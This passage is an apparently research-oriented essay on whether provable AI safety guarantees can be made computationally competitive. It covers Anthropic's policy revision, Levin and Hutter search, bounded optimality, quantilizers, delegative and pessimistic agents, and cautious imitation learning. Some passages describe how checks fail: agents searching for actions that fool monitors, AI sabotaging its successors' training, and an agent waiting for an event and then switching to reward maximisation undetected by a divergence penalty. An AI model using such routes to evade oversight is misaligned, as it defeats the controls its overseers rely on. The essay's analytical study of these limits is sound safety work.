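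Anthropic's explanation resembles the competitiveness argument. It writes that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company adds that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research, and the world might end up less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation as reasons.

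Some details make the change less dramatic than this suggests. The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who pushed for the change within Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise its policy. Earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers blaming competitive pressure oversimplified but not wrong, and reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word. Anthropic says that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses and reckless ones pull ahead, hasn't yet arisen. So the episode is evidence about what one company expects, but it doesn't show how much a burdensome safety measure would set that company back.

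Anthropic still plans to take some measures whatever its competitors do, including filters against help with chemical and biological weapons and centralised logs of all critical AI-development work. These measures require money and computation. The evidence is consistent with companies accepting small overheads even if their competitors don't, but not promising to accept large ones. The policy also gives a rough figure for what counts as competitive, although in a different context. One of its tests for whether AI can replace Anthropic's researchers is whether it can do so at a cost "within a factor of 5".

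The same dispute came up briefly in the 2019 thread, where a commenter predicted that BoMAI's owners would have a strong incentive to disable the safety measures and run the system continuously in the outside world. Cohen replied that nobody who believed this would wipe out humanity would do it, and that BoMAI didn't add to any existing pressure. The commenter objected that the problem was other operators, such as those in a rival country. Cohen asked what could solve a race to the bottom other than technical proposals combined with treaties, and thought researchers could work on the two one at a time.

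That division of labour is sensible up to a point, but the two tasks aren't independent. A treaty that requires every developer to use 10% more computation is much easier to agree on, and much less tempting to break, than one that requires $10^{12}$ times as much.

### When a costly safe agent still matters

A project with no serious competitor could accept the overhead if it had enough money and time to wait. It could run an agent with a 1,000-fold overhead on the problems where safety matters most.

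Coordination could have the same effect. Anthropic publishes both plans it will follow alone and recommendations for the whole industry. It says it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally, but it has made some commitments that apply when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It thinks the recommendations would probably be best implemented by having third parties judge developers' arguments that their systems are safe. Under such a regime, a design that has a safety proof but needs far more computation would be more attractive than it is in a race, because every developer would bear similar burdens.

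A developer can also confine the cost to a few actions. If a fraction $f$ of the work goes to an agent with overhead $r$, and the rest to an ordinary one, total computation rises by a factor of

$$1+f\,(r-1).$$

A 100-fold overhead on 0.1% of actions raises total computation by about 10%, assuming that every action would otherwise take the same amount. At $g=5$, the resulting delay is about three weeks, compared with 2.9 years if the overhead applied to every action.

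Someone has to pick out the right 0.1%, though some candidates are fairly obvious. Anthropic expects that, in the near term, the risk of AI sabotage will come mostly from systems that AI companies use extensively in their own work, where a system could influence how its successors are trained or distort the evidence about their safety. A company could reserve its best-understood agent, which needs the most computation, for these tasks, just as it lets only a few employees make payments. But if it misses one dangerous action in twenty, and all dangerous actions are equally risky, even a perfect agent can remove at most 95% of the risk. Harm could also come from a long series of actions that each look routine, in which case there is no small set of critical actions to pick out.

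Using the safe agent for only some actions can make a 100-fold or 1,000-fold overhead acceptable, but it can help little with an exponential one. If the overhead is $2^{50}$-fold, a developer who wants to add only 10% to total computation could use the safe agent for only about one action in $10^{16}$.

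## Can the cost of computation be written into the guarantee?

A theorem about the limit can hold for an agent with an overhead of $2^{50}$ even if the overhead appears nowhere in the theorem. Computer science has had the same difficulty since the 1970s with algorithms that are provably optimal but far too slow to use. Their optimality theorems do include the overhead, but in a constant that asymptotic notation omits.

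### Three optimal algorithms

Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, solves problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a number. It runs all programs in parallel, gives a program of $\ell$ bits a share $2^{-\ell}$ of the computing time, and checks every output until one is correct. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the bound. If a program $p$ solves problem $x$, Levin search takes at most

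$$2^{\ell(p)}\cdot \mathrm{time}^+_p(x),$$

where $\mathrm{time}^+_p(x)$ is the time $p$ needs plus the time to check its answer. The factor $2^{\ell(p)}$ is the same for every $x$. By the usual standard, which ignores constant factors, Levin search is therefore as fast as any program that solves the problem.

For a program of 100 bits, the factor is about $10^{30}$. If that program runs in a microsecond, Levin search could take $4\times10^{16}$ years, around three million times the age of the universe. *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (Levin, 2022) acknowledges that this concept of optimality ignores constant factors "completely".

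The factor doesn't always make the search impractical. *The program is still there* (2026) describes the computation required with a single number, $Kt=\ell(p)+\log_2 t(p)$, where $t(p)$ is the program's running time. One extra bit of length adds as much to this number as doubling the running time. A 20-bit program that runs for a million steps takes about $10^{12}$ steps to find, or 17 minutes at a billion steps per second. Hutter notes that researchers have used Levin search on some difficult machine-learning problems.

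Hutter's own algorithm removes the large factor. It starts from a program $p^*$ that specifies the problem correctly but may be slow. It spends 10% of its time listing mathematical proofs, and keeps each one which shows that some program $p$ always gives the same answers as $p^*$ within a time bound $t_p$. Another 10% goes to computing those bounds for the problem at hand, and 80% to running the program with the lowest bound so far. The total time is at most

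$$5\,t_p(x)+d_p\cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)+c_p$$

for every $p$ that has such a proof, where $\mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time it takes to compute the bound. Nobody has to know $p$ in advance. For example, it was unknown when Hutter wrote whether two $n\times n$ matrices can be multiplied in about $n^2\log n$ steps. If some program provably does this, Hutter's algorithm is at most about five times slower on large enough matrices.

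The overhead is now in $c_p$, which grows with 2 to the power of the proof's length. For a proof of 1,000 bits, Hutter's formula gives roughly $10^{309}$ steps. He presents the result partly as a warning about $O()$ notation, in which $10^{42}$ counts as $O(1)$. He also notes that the algorithm can save its progress through the proofs, so that it runs these $c_p$ steps only once. According to *The New AI*, an additive constant is generally preferable to a multiplicative one, but either can make a universal search infeasible.

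*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* applies similar ideas to agents. It describes AIXI, an agent that no computer can run. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent earns a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more. But *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that this ideal leaves out the agent's own computation. AIXItl is a computable version that competes only with programs of at most $l$ bits that use at most $t$ steps per action.

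Before it acts, AIXItl goes through all proofs of a given length and keeps the programs that provably never overestimate their expected reward. At every step it runs all of these programs. Each outputs an action and an estimate of its expected reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. No other program with a short enough proof gives a higher estimate. AIXItl excludes any program without such a proof, even one that would act well.

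Each action takes on the order of $t\cdot 2^l$ steps. With $l=100$ and $t$ equal to one second of computing, that is about $4\times10^{22}$ years per action. The search through the proofs adds to this time, and it typically takes even longer because the proofs are longer than the programs.

The theorem about AIXItl is impractical, but its form is useful. It compares an agent with every rival that gets a given amount of computation, when the agent gets a stated multiple of that amount.

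### Bounded optimality

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian turned this kind of comparison into a general definition. A perfectly rational agent always takes the best action given what it has observed, but choosing takes time, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments. A program that eventually finds the best action is a poor substitute. Russell and Subramanian write that a chess program of this kind will choose the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long.

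They therefore ask which program is best, rather than which action. Let $V(l,M,\mathbf{E})$ be the value that program $l$ achieves when it runs on machine $M$ in a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$. The environment keeps changing while the program computes, so a chess program that exceeds its time limit loses the game. The program is bounded-optimal if it is

$$l_{\mathrm{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal{L}_M}V(l,M,\mathbf{E}),$$

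where $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that $M$ can run. This set is finite, so a best program always exists. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, and at least one of them is the best at tournament chess on that computer. Russell and Subramanian joke that they are not yet ready to announce which.

They do find the best program for a much simpler agent, which sorts letters by postcode and has to finish each letter before the next one arrives. At six letters per minute in their simulation, the best sequence of neural networks did about 7% better than the best single network, with no extra computing power.

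Since exact optimality is hard to prove for anything more complicated, they also define asymptotic bounded optimality. Let $V^*(l,M,n)$ be the lowest value that program $l$ achieves on $M$ in any environment of complexity $n$. The program qualifies if

$$\exists k,n_0\ \ \forall l'\ \ \forall n>n_0:\quad V^*(l,kM,n)\ \ge\ V^*(l',M,n),$$

where $kM$ is the machine $M$ made $k$ times faster. In words, on a machine $k$ times faster, the program does at least as well as any program does on the original machine, for all sufficiently hard problems.

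Giving an agent a faster machine differs from giving it more time, because an agent that gets four times as long to decide whether to brake still hits the obstacle. Russell and Subramanian add that their programs control their own running time and trade it off against answer quality, so "let it run $k$ times longer" has no clear meaning.

Their worked case has three decision rules. Rule 1 takes 2 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.2, rule 2 takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and rule 3 takes 7 seconds for 0.7. The deadline comes at a random moment in the first 10 seconds, and the agent then gives the best answer it has. One optimal program runs rule 1 and then rule 2. It has an answer worth 0.2 from second 2 and one worth 0.5 from second 7, which gives an average value of

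$$0.5\cdot 0.2+0.3\cdot 0.5=0.25 .$$

Suppose the designer doesn't know when the deadline might come. Russell and Subramanian build a universal program that runs, one after another, the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then 2, 4, 8 and so on. In this example, it runs nothing for the first deadline, rule 1 for the second and third, and rule 3 for the fourth. On the original machine, it finishes rule 3 only after 11 seconds and averages 0.16. On a machine four times faster, it finishes rule 1 after half a second and rule 3 after 2.75 seconds, and its average rises to about 0.55.

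At every moment, the universal program on the faster machine has an answer at least as good as that of the optimal program on the slower one. A factor of 4 is enough for any deadline because rounding the deadline up to the next power of two at most doubles the time, and running all the shorter programs first at most doubles it again. For this deadline, a machine about a third faster would be enough to reach 0.25. The larger factor $k=4$ allows for not knowing the deadline, and a designer could provide that much extra speed.

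### Safety at overhead k

The definition can be adapted to safety, though the version below does not come from the literature. Take a design $D$, a class of environments, and some notion $S_t$ of acting safely at step $t$. The design is safe at overhead $k$ if it meets two conditions.

The risk condition is a finite-time bound, with stated numbers for the period $T$ and the risk $\delta$. In every environment in the class, when $D$ runs on $kM$,

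$$P\big[\,\forall t\le T:\ S_t\,\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

The usefulness condition is that, for some $n_0$, every program $l'$ and all $n>n_0$,

$$V^*(D,kM,n)\ \ge\ V^*(l',M,n).$$

Here $V^*$ measures how useful the work is to the people who asked for it, so an agent gains nothing by tampering with its reward. The programs $l'$ include the best agent anyone could build without regard to safety.

Both conditions have to hold on the same machine. Otherwise a design could qualify by being safe on a slow machine, where it can do little, and useful on a fast one, where nobody has bounded the risk. The risk condition has no $n_0$, because it has to cover disasters on easy tasks too.

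This addresses the competitiveness argument against BoMAI, because a design that becomes safe only by becoming useless fails the usefulness condition at every reasonable $k$.

### Two simple designs

**Simulating first.** Suppose an agent's job is to write programs and run them on its own computer, for at most an hour each and without outside input. The forbidden event is the deletion of a certain file. A gatekeeper runs each program in a perfect simulation for the full hour, and lets the agent run it only if the file survives. If harmless programs are enough to do the job, the design is safe at overhead 2, with $\delta=0$. The overhead is 2 because a machine twice as fast can complete both the simulation and the real run in an hour.

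*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) gives a short argument that a gatekeeper can't, in general, save time by reading a program instead of running it. A program can run the gatekeeper on itself and then do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts, so any gatekeeper that answers before the hour is up is wrong about that program. A time limit makes the question answerable but doesn't provide a general shortcut. Faster checks remain possible if the agent may write only certain kinds of programs.

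The time limit matters even when memory is limited. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows that safety is decidable by simulation for agents with bounded resources, because their programs always halt or repeat. But a program with 100 bits of memory can go through $2^{100}$ states before it repeats, so a proof of decidability, like a proof of optimality, can leave out how much computation is needed.

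The overhead also depends on the task. If a program takes ten yes-or-no inputs from the outside world while it runs, the gatekeeper has to simulate all 1,024 combinations, and $k$ rises to 1,025. With 50 inputs, $k$ is about $10^{15}$, and if the number of inputs has no limit, no fixed $k$ is large enough. The gatekeeper could instead wait for each real input and simulate only as far as the next one. That brings $k$ back to 2, but the gatekeeper may then have to stop a program halfway, which can itself do harm, for example if the program has just switched off a cooling pump.

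**Repeated checks.** A second design runs $m$ checks on each action that an unrestricted agent proposes, and does nothing at that step if any check rejects the action. Suppose each check takes as much computation as choosing the action, never rejects a harmless action, and misses a harmful one with probability 1/10, independently of the other checks. The total risk over $N$ actions is then at most $N\cdot10^{-m}$. Eight checks are enough to keep the risk to 1% over a million actions, so the design is safe at overhead 9 if useful work never requires a harmful action. For a billion actions, the same risk requires eleven checks and an overhead of 12.

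These figures are excellent, but they depend on independence. If one harmful action in 10,000 fools every check, and the agent proposes a million harmful actions, about 100 get through whatever the value of $k$. An agent that searches for actions that pass the checks would find such actions more often than by chance.

### Weaknesses of the definition

The usefulness condition is also a limit guarantee, with the limit taken in the difficulty of the problem. A design satisfies it even if it does nothing on every task of complexity below $10^{30}$, as long as it matches the best agent above that. One remedy is to give a number for the threshold $n_0$, just as a finite-time bound gives a number for the time.

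Russell and Subramanian's average-case definition offers another remedy, because it has no $n_0$. It compares expected values over a probability distribution of environments:

$$\exists k\ \ \forall l':\quad V(l,kM,\mathbf{E})\ \ge\ V(l',M,\mathbf{E}).$$

The designer then has to know which tasks the agent will meet and how often. The risk condition still applies in each environment separately, so it would exclude a rare disaster that an average could hide.

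The definition also sets no limit on $k$. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with an asymptotically bounded-optimal program "unless $k$ were enormous". Without a number for $k$, "safe at some overhead" would be as uninformative as a vacuous bound. The factor can easily become very large, as in the AIXItl theorem, where it is $2^l$.

The value of $k$ also does not automatically include one-off computation. If a design needs $S$ steps of preparation and then does work that takes an unrestricted agent $N$ steps, the true overhead is at least $S/N$. Hutter's preparation takes $10^{309}$ steps. Even if the work takes $10^{20}$ steps, or about three thousand years at a billion steps per second, the overhead is at least $10^{289}$. The same accounting applies to a safety method that adds computation to training but leaves the finished agent as fast as before.

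The hardest problem is that nobody knows the best unrestricted agent. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no agent is asymptotically optimal in the strong sense. A fixed machine has a best program, but finding it among $2^{2^{26}}$ candidates is infeasible. Proving that an agent beats a weaker one may be of little use. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes a version of AIXI that provably beats every brute-force chess player with time $t$ per move, if it gets $2^l$ times as long. Even if it needed no extra time, the result would be useless in practice, because a brute-force player with a reasonable amount of time plays very badly.

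A developer could instead compare the safe design with the best known agent. This makes $k$ measurable, but $k$ changes with every new technique. If a discovery makes unrestricted agents ten times as efficient and the safe design can't use it, an overhead of 5 becomes 50.

The two simple designs avoid this problem because each is a wrapper around some other agent. A proof about a wrapper can show that for any agent $l'$, the wrapped version of $l'$ on $kM$ is safe and at least as useful as $l'$ on $M$, so nobody has to know which $l'$ is best. But the most capable agent is then inside the safe design, and the checks have to withstand whatever it proposes.

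Finally, no $k$ works for a task that only harmful actions can accomplish. Published theorems generally compare the design with the best *safe* agent instead. That makes the usefulness condition much easier to meet, but it leaves out how much a developer gives up by choosing safety at all.

### Published results

A non-exhaustive search of work from 2025 and 2026 on resource-bounded and safe learning agents found no result that meets both conditions. The nearest is in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh et al., 2025). Its agent tries to maximise reward while keeping a second score, which represents safety, above a threshold in every episode. It uses optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of safety. It starts with a policy that its designers know to be safe, and uses that policy until it has enough data to find others whose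 pessimistic safety estimates are above the threshold.

With high probability, every policy the agent uses meets the safety constraint, and the agent's regret over $K$ episodes grows only as $\sqrt K$, apart from logarithmic factors. Its computation grows polynomially and doesn't depend on the number of possible states. The best earlier algorithm for the same constraint sometimes violated it and needed on the order of $K^H$ computation, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode. For 1,000 episodes of ten steps, $K^H$ is $10^{30}$.

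This is progress on bounding computation, but it falls short of safety at overhead $k$. Kitamura and colleagues measure regret against the best safe policy. They show that the computation is polynomial but don't compare it with what an unrestricted agent needs. The constraint applies to the expected score, so a policy that scores 10 in 99% of episodes and 0 in the rest satisfies a threshold of 9. The guarantee is therefore weak if a score of 0 means that somebody dies.

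The regret bound is also large. It is roughly $\sqrt{d^5H^8K}/\xi$, where $d$ is the number of features that describe the environment and $\xi$ is the margin by which the known policy is safe. With $d=H=10$ and $\xi=1$, and ignoring logarithms and constants, this is about $3\times10^6\sqrt K$. The agent can't lose more than 10 units of reward per episode, so the bound is vacuous for the first $10^{11}$ episodes. The actual regret may be far lower.

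Other recent results also pair a strong risk condition with a weaker usefulness condition. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) presents an algorithm that returns a safe policy whenever somebody stops it. The paper gives an explicit bound on the number of episodes needed to keep each update safe with a chosen probability. Its performance guarantee, however, holds only in the limit, where the algorithm converges to the neighbourhood of a point that satisfies the standard conditions for a constrained optimum.

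*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method that keeps an agent safe with high probability during both learning and operation. It also bounds the number of rounds the agent needs to get close to the best target. The method trains a policy on existing data and then adjusts only its target reward and target safety score, so the best target is the best safe setting of those two numbers.

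The agent in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) is meant to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as a mentor does. In *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), Plaut does without a mentor and lets the agent abstain in unfamiliar situations, but the regret bound grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Plaut considers the bound most meaningful when the input has few dimensions.

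*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) proposes judging an agent's decisions relative to the information, time and resources it had. *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees* (2026) formalizes a similar idea by comparing an agent only with alternatives that stay within a stated budget after every task, with failed internal attempts counted toward that budget. The usefulness condition needs this kind of comparison, although a limit on computation isn't a limit on harm.

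Measurement may be a more practical way to estimate $k$ than proof. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) defines the "alignment tax" as the capability a model loses when developers train it to meet a fixed safety target, and proposes expressing that loss as an equivalent reduction in training computation. For example, if a model drops to the level of one trained with 20% less computation, $k$ is 1.25. The framework also covers whether this burden becomes negligible, keeps pace or increases without bound as models grow. That is the right question about $k$, but the safety target is a maximum rate of violations on a particular evaluation, so the estimate covers only the failures that the evaluation can detect.

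## What do guarantees for finite times promise, and at what cost?

Four designs have theorems that bound harm while the agent is running, not only in the limit. Unlike an evaluation, these theorems also cover harms that nobody specified in advance. All four designs rely on a trusted person, either as a source of ordinary actions or as someone the agent can ask. They need very different amounts of computation, data and human time before their bounds rule anything out.

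### Sampling from ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer while she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the design and illustrated the problem with the example of an agent that maximises its stock market winnings. Such an agent would not consider whether it might accidentally cause a crash, because its utility function doesn't include crashes.

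A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions that a trusted person might take. By the definition in Ryan Carey's post *When to use quantilization* (2019), a $q$-quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility and returns a random one from the top fraction $q$ of the distribution. No action therefore becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. Write $D(a)$ for the base probability of action $a$, $Q(a)$ for the quantilizer's, and $c(a)\ge 0$ for the harm it does. Then

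$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\ \le\ \frac1q\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

The designer doesn't need to know $c$. If the person's actions cause a disaster with probability $10^{-6}$ and $q=0.01$, the quantilizer's risk is at most $10^{-4}$ per choice.

Without more information, a designer can't do better than this. All of the unknown harm might come from whichever action the agent has made disproportionately likely, so the only protection is to cap the factor by which the agent can raise any action's probability. With a cap of $1/q$, the agent gets the highest expected utility by moving all the probability to the top fraction $q$.

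The computation is modest. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes sampling repeatedly from a generative model and returning the best result. With 100 samples, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as under the model, so the risk is again at most $10^{-4}$, but the result falls in the top 1% only about 63% of the time. Raising this to 99% takes 459 samples and raises the risk bound to about $4.6\times10^{-4}$.

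Over 1,000 separate choices at $q=0.01$, the risks add up to at most 10%, compared with 0.1% for the person. This sum assumes that the person's risk would still be $10^{-6}$ in every situation the quantilizer reaches, including those the person would never have reached. It also assumes that each disaster results from a single choice. Suppose instead that a disaster takes three actions in a row, each with a base probability of 1/1000. The person would cause it with probability $10^{-9}$, but the quantilizer can raise the probability of each action to 1/10 and that of the disaster to 1/1000. A designer can avoid this by quantilizing once over whole plans, but the agent then gets only one selection from the top 1% instead of 1,000.

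Selecting among plans can multiply the chances of success and of disaster by up to the same factor. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* notes that a single sample from a good person's actions is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. If one plan in 1,000 would succeed and one in a million would be disastrous, sampling from the top 0.1% of plans ($q=0.001$) can make success nearly certain with at most a 0.1% risk of disaster. If only one plan in a billion would succeed, the agent needs about a billion samples, and the bound on the risk exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The post suggests conditioning the model on an unusually capable person. This makes success more likely, but the designer then has to estimate the risk of disaster under the new distribution.

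Carey's post gives a reason to trust the base distribution. Teachers may leave some failures out of a reward function, but they shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. But a base risk of $10^{-6}$ is hard to check, since establishing with 95% confidence that the risk is at most that low would take about three million disaster-free trials. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. The sampling is practical enough, but it may not be practical to obtain a base distribution with a known, tiny risk.

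### Asking about possible traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proposes an agent that, unlike a quantilizer, learns which rare actions are dangerous by observing an advisor. At each step the agent either acts or delegates to the advisor, and if it delegates, it sees which action the advisor takes.

The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must take one of the best long-term actions with a probability above some $\varepsilon$. An advisor that meets these conditions may still be a poor guide, because if all actions are safe, even one that picks at random meets them. An agent that always delegated could therefore get very little reward.

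The agent has $N$ hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor. It draws one according to its posterior weight, follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps, and then draws again. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the advisor would never take that action here, and if so, it delegates to the advisor.

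Suppose that under one hypothesis action $a$ is safe and $b$ is a trap, and under a second hypothesis the reverse is true. Whichever action the agent prefers, one of the hypotheses implies that the advisor would never take it, so the agent delegates. The advisor takes $a$, which rules out the second hypothesis, and the agent never has to delegate again.

In more complicated cases, an improbable hypothesis could keep the agent delegating for a very long time, so the agent discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold $\eta$. With $N$ hypotheses, the chance of ever discarding the true one is at most $\eta(N-1)$, or 0.9% for $N=10$ and $\eta=0.001$. In return, each delegation provides information at least proportional to $\eta\varepsilon$, and there is only $\ln N$ to learn in total. For the same values and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this limits the expected number of delegations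 to about 23,000, up to a constant factor.

The resulting regret bound is

$$\text{regret}\ <\ C\left[N^6\,\ln N\left(\tfrac1\varepsilon+|\mathcal A|\right)(\bar t+1)\,(1-\gamma)\right]^{1/4},$$

where regret is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions, $\bar t$ reflects how costly a recoverable mistake can be, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The bound grows roughly as $N^{1.5}$ and doesn't depend on the number of states, though that number has to be finite.

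A commenter under *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* called this method safe "not just asymptotically", but described its bound only for $\gamma$ going to 1. Kosoy's inequality is stronger than that description because it holds at every fixed $\gamma$ above a stated threshold. It also limits the risk from traps. If the best policy receives a reward of 1 at every step and a trap gives 0 forever, a regret of 1% implies that the chance of entering the trap within the first $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps is at most about 2.7%.

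So the claim is right about the form of the theorem, but the theorem doesn't give a numerical bound, because it asserts only that some constant $C$ exists. Suppose $C=1$, with ten hypotheses, ten actions, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\bar t=9$. The bound is then vacuous unless the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ exceeds about 460 million steps, and it reaches 1% only at $4.6\times10^{16}$ steps. With 1,000 hypotheses, reaching 1% requires a horizon of about $10^{29}$ steps. If the hypotheses were all the programs of 100 bits, $N^6$ alone would be about $10^{180}$.

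The designer has to fix $\gamma$ in advance, so longer experience doesn't improve the bound for an agent that is already running. The agent updates $N$ weights at each step and needs the best policy for each of $N$ known, finite environments, so the computation is manageable if $N$ is small.

The condition that the advisor never destroys long-term value is also very strong. The commenter described a generalisation that allows a small chance of such a loss, which matters if the agent is supposed to protect people from a threat that the advisor couldn't stop. The commenter also proposed borrowing the argument for quantilizers, that a policy close enough to the advisor's will lose long-term value only slowly if the advisor does.

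### Planning for the worst case

Kosoy's agent needs a finite list of hypotheses, but the pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter can have infinitely many. The risk that the pessimistic agent is ever the first to cause an event $E$ is at most $(1-\beta)/w(\mu_E)$, where $\mu_E$ is the world-model that predicts zero reward once $E$ has happened. For $\beta=1-10^{-8}$ and $w(\mu_E)=10^{-6}$, this bound is 1%.

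At this $\beta$, the agent ignores only models whose combined weight is below $10^{-8}$, so it can't ignore $\mu_E$ unless the weight of $\mu_E$ falls to a hundredth of its initial value. By Doob's martingale inequality, the chance that the weight ever falls that far is at most 1%. While the agent considers $\mu_E$, any policy that is about to cause $E$ has a worst-case value of 0, and the agent prefers any policy with a positive worst-case value. If there is no such policy, it asks the mentor.

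Cohen and Hutter argue that a low prior weight for the truth matters less than it seems, because an initial period of actions by the mentor could raise it. But this doesn't change the weight of $\mu_E$ relative to the truth, which stays fixed while $E$ hasn't happened. Suppose that $E$ takes 20 extra bits to describe and each bit halves the prior. Then $\mu_E$ never has more than about a millionth of the weight of the truth, and $\beta$ has to be about $1-10^{-8}$ however much data the agent has. For a disaster that takes 1,000 bits to describe, $1-\beta$ would have to be about $10^{-303}$. The length of this description determines how pessimistic the agent must be, even though the designer doesn't have to write it.

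An agent this pessimistic has to consider many models in which its actions earn nothing, so it may keep asking the mentor for a very long time. It asks when its worst-case value is 0, and also when the mentor would do sufficiently better according to a randomly drawn world-model and model of the mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking goes to 0, but they give no rate.

The theorem covers beneficial events as well as disasters. A sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to cure a disease unless the mentor takes the decisive step, but it can still outperform the mentor in familiar situations. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 1/2, and the agent comes to choose the better action more than half the time.

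### Copying with caution

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies a similar method to imitating a person, and it does bound how often the agent asks for help. Its theorems hold without resets, whereas earlier theorems about imitation assumed that the environment restarts, so that no mistake is permanent.

The imitator keeps a posterior over models of the demonstrator. It considers every model whose posterior weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability $\theta_t$ the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

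In a toy example, the demonstrator recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. After 1,000 steps, the models under consideration gave one recommendation probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44. The true probability was 0.22, but the imitator would make this recommendation on its own with a probability of only 0.11.

The two main bounds are

$$P\big[\text{true model considered at every step}\big]\ \ge\ 1-\frac{\alpha}{w(\pi^d)},$$

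$$\mathbb E\sum_t\theta_t^3\ \le\ |\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w(\pi^d)}+12\right),$$

where $w(\pi^d)$ is the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy, which must be among the models. While the true model is under consideration, the imitator never takes an action on its own that the demonstrator would never take. For a 1% risk of losing the true model, $\alpha$ has to be a hundredth of its prior weight, and the second bound then grows with the fourth power of $1/w(\pi^d)$.

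The second bound is about $10^9$ even if the true model starts with a weight of 1/2 and there are only two actions, so it rules out nothing for the first billion steps. If the true model takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound exceeds $10^{1200}$. The bound also allows infinitely many questions. For example, if $\theta_t=t^{-0.4}$, the sum of cubes is finite, but the imitator would ask about 6,600 times in the first million steps.

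In the restaurant example, the imitator asked far fewer questions than the bound allows. There were 531,441 possible demonstrators, and $\alpha$ was $10^{-14}$. With equal prior weights, the chance of ever losing the true model is at most about $5\times10^{-9}$. The bound on questions is about $2\times10^{50}$, but the imitator asked an average of only 487 per run over 20 runs of 32,768 steps. That is about 4% of the recommendations, and none of the clients left. The example favours the imitator because every possible demonstrator has the same simple structure.

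Cohen and colleagues also bound the probability of events that the demonstrator would be unlikely to cause. In the two-action case with a prior weight of 1/2 and $\alpha=0.005$, the bound keeps the probability of such an event below 1% over 1,000 steps only if the demonstrator would cause it with a probability below about $10^{-199{,}000}$.

A simpler calculation, which isn't in the paper, shows why rare events are difficult and when they become manageable. As long as the true model is under consideration, an imitator that asks the demonstrator with probability $\theta_t$ is at most $1+\theta_t$ times as likely as the demonstrator to take any given action. Over 1,000 steps, these factors multiply to about $10^{41}$ if $\theta_t$ is 0.1, but to only 2.7 if it is 0.001. The imitator has access to $\theta_t$, so a designer could let the demonstrator take every action at first, hand control to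 the imitator once $\theta_t$ is small, and stop the imitator when the product exceeds 10.

### Staying close to an imperfect copy

The theorem about quantilizers limits their risk relative to that of the base distribution. If the base distribution is a learned model of a person, the theorem doesn't limit harm relative to the person. Cohen and colleagues show that the same problem affects the penalty developers use to keep language models close to a trusted policy.

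Suppose a person would never send a certain command, but an imitator gives it a probability of 1/1000. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has a divergence of 0 from the imitator. The person's divergence from the imitator is only about 0.001, which is the kind of error that training reduces. But the agent's divergence from the person is infinite, because the agent sometimes does something the person never does.

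Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis. If an event $E$ has never happened and is easy to describe, such as the start of the year 2100, then for every hypothesis about the person there is another that agrees with it until $E$ happens and then switches to a policy that nearly maximises the agent's reward. Adding the switch takes $\Delta$ bits to describe the reward function, the event, a search for the policy and a number that the search needs. Data from before $E$ can't distinguish the two hypotheses, just as uneventful data can't distinguish BoMAI's models $\nu^\dagger$ and $\nu^\star$.

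After $E$, the imitator therefore gives the reward-maximising policy at least a $2^{-\Delta}$ share of its prediction. An agent can wait for $E$ and then follow this policy with a total divergence from the imitator of at most about $\Delta$ bits. If $\Delta=100$ and the agent takes a million more actions, that averages at most about 0.0001 bits per action. This bound holds no matter how safely the person behaved in the data.

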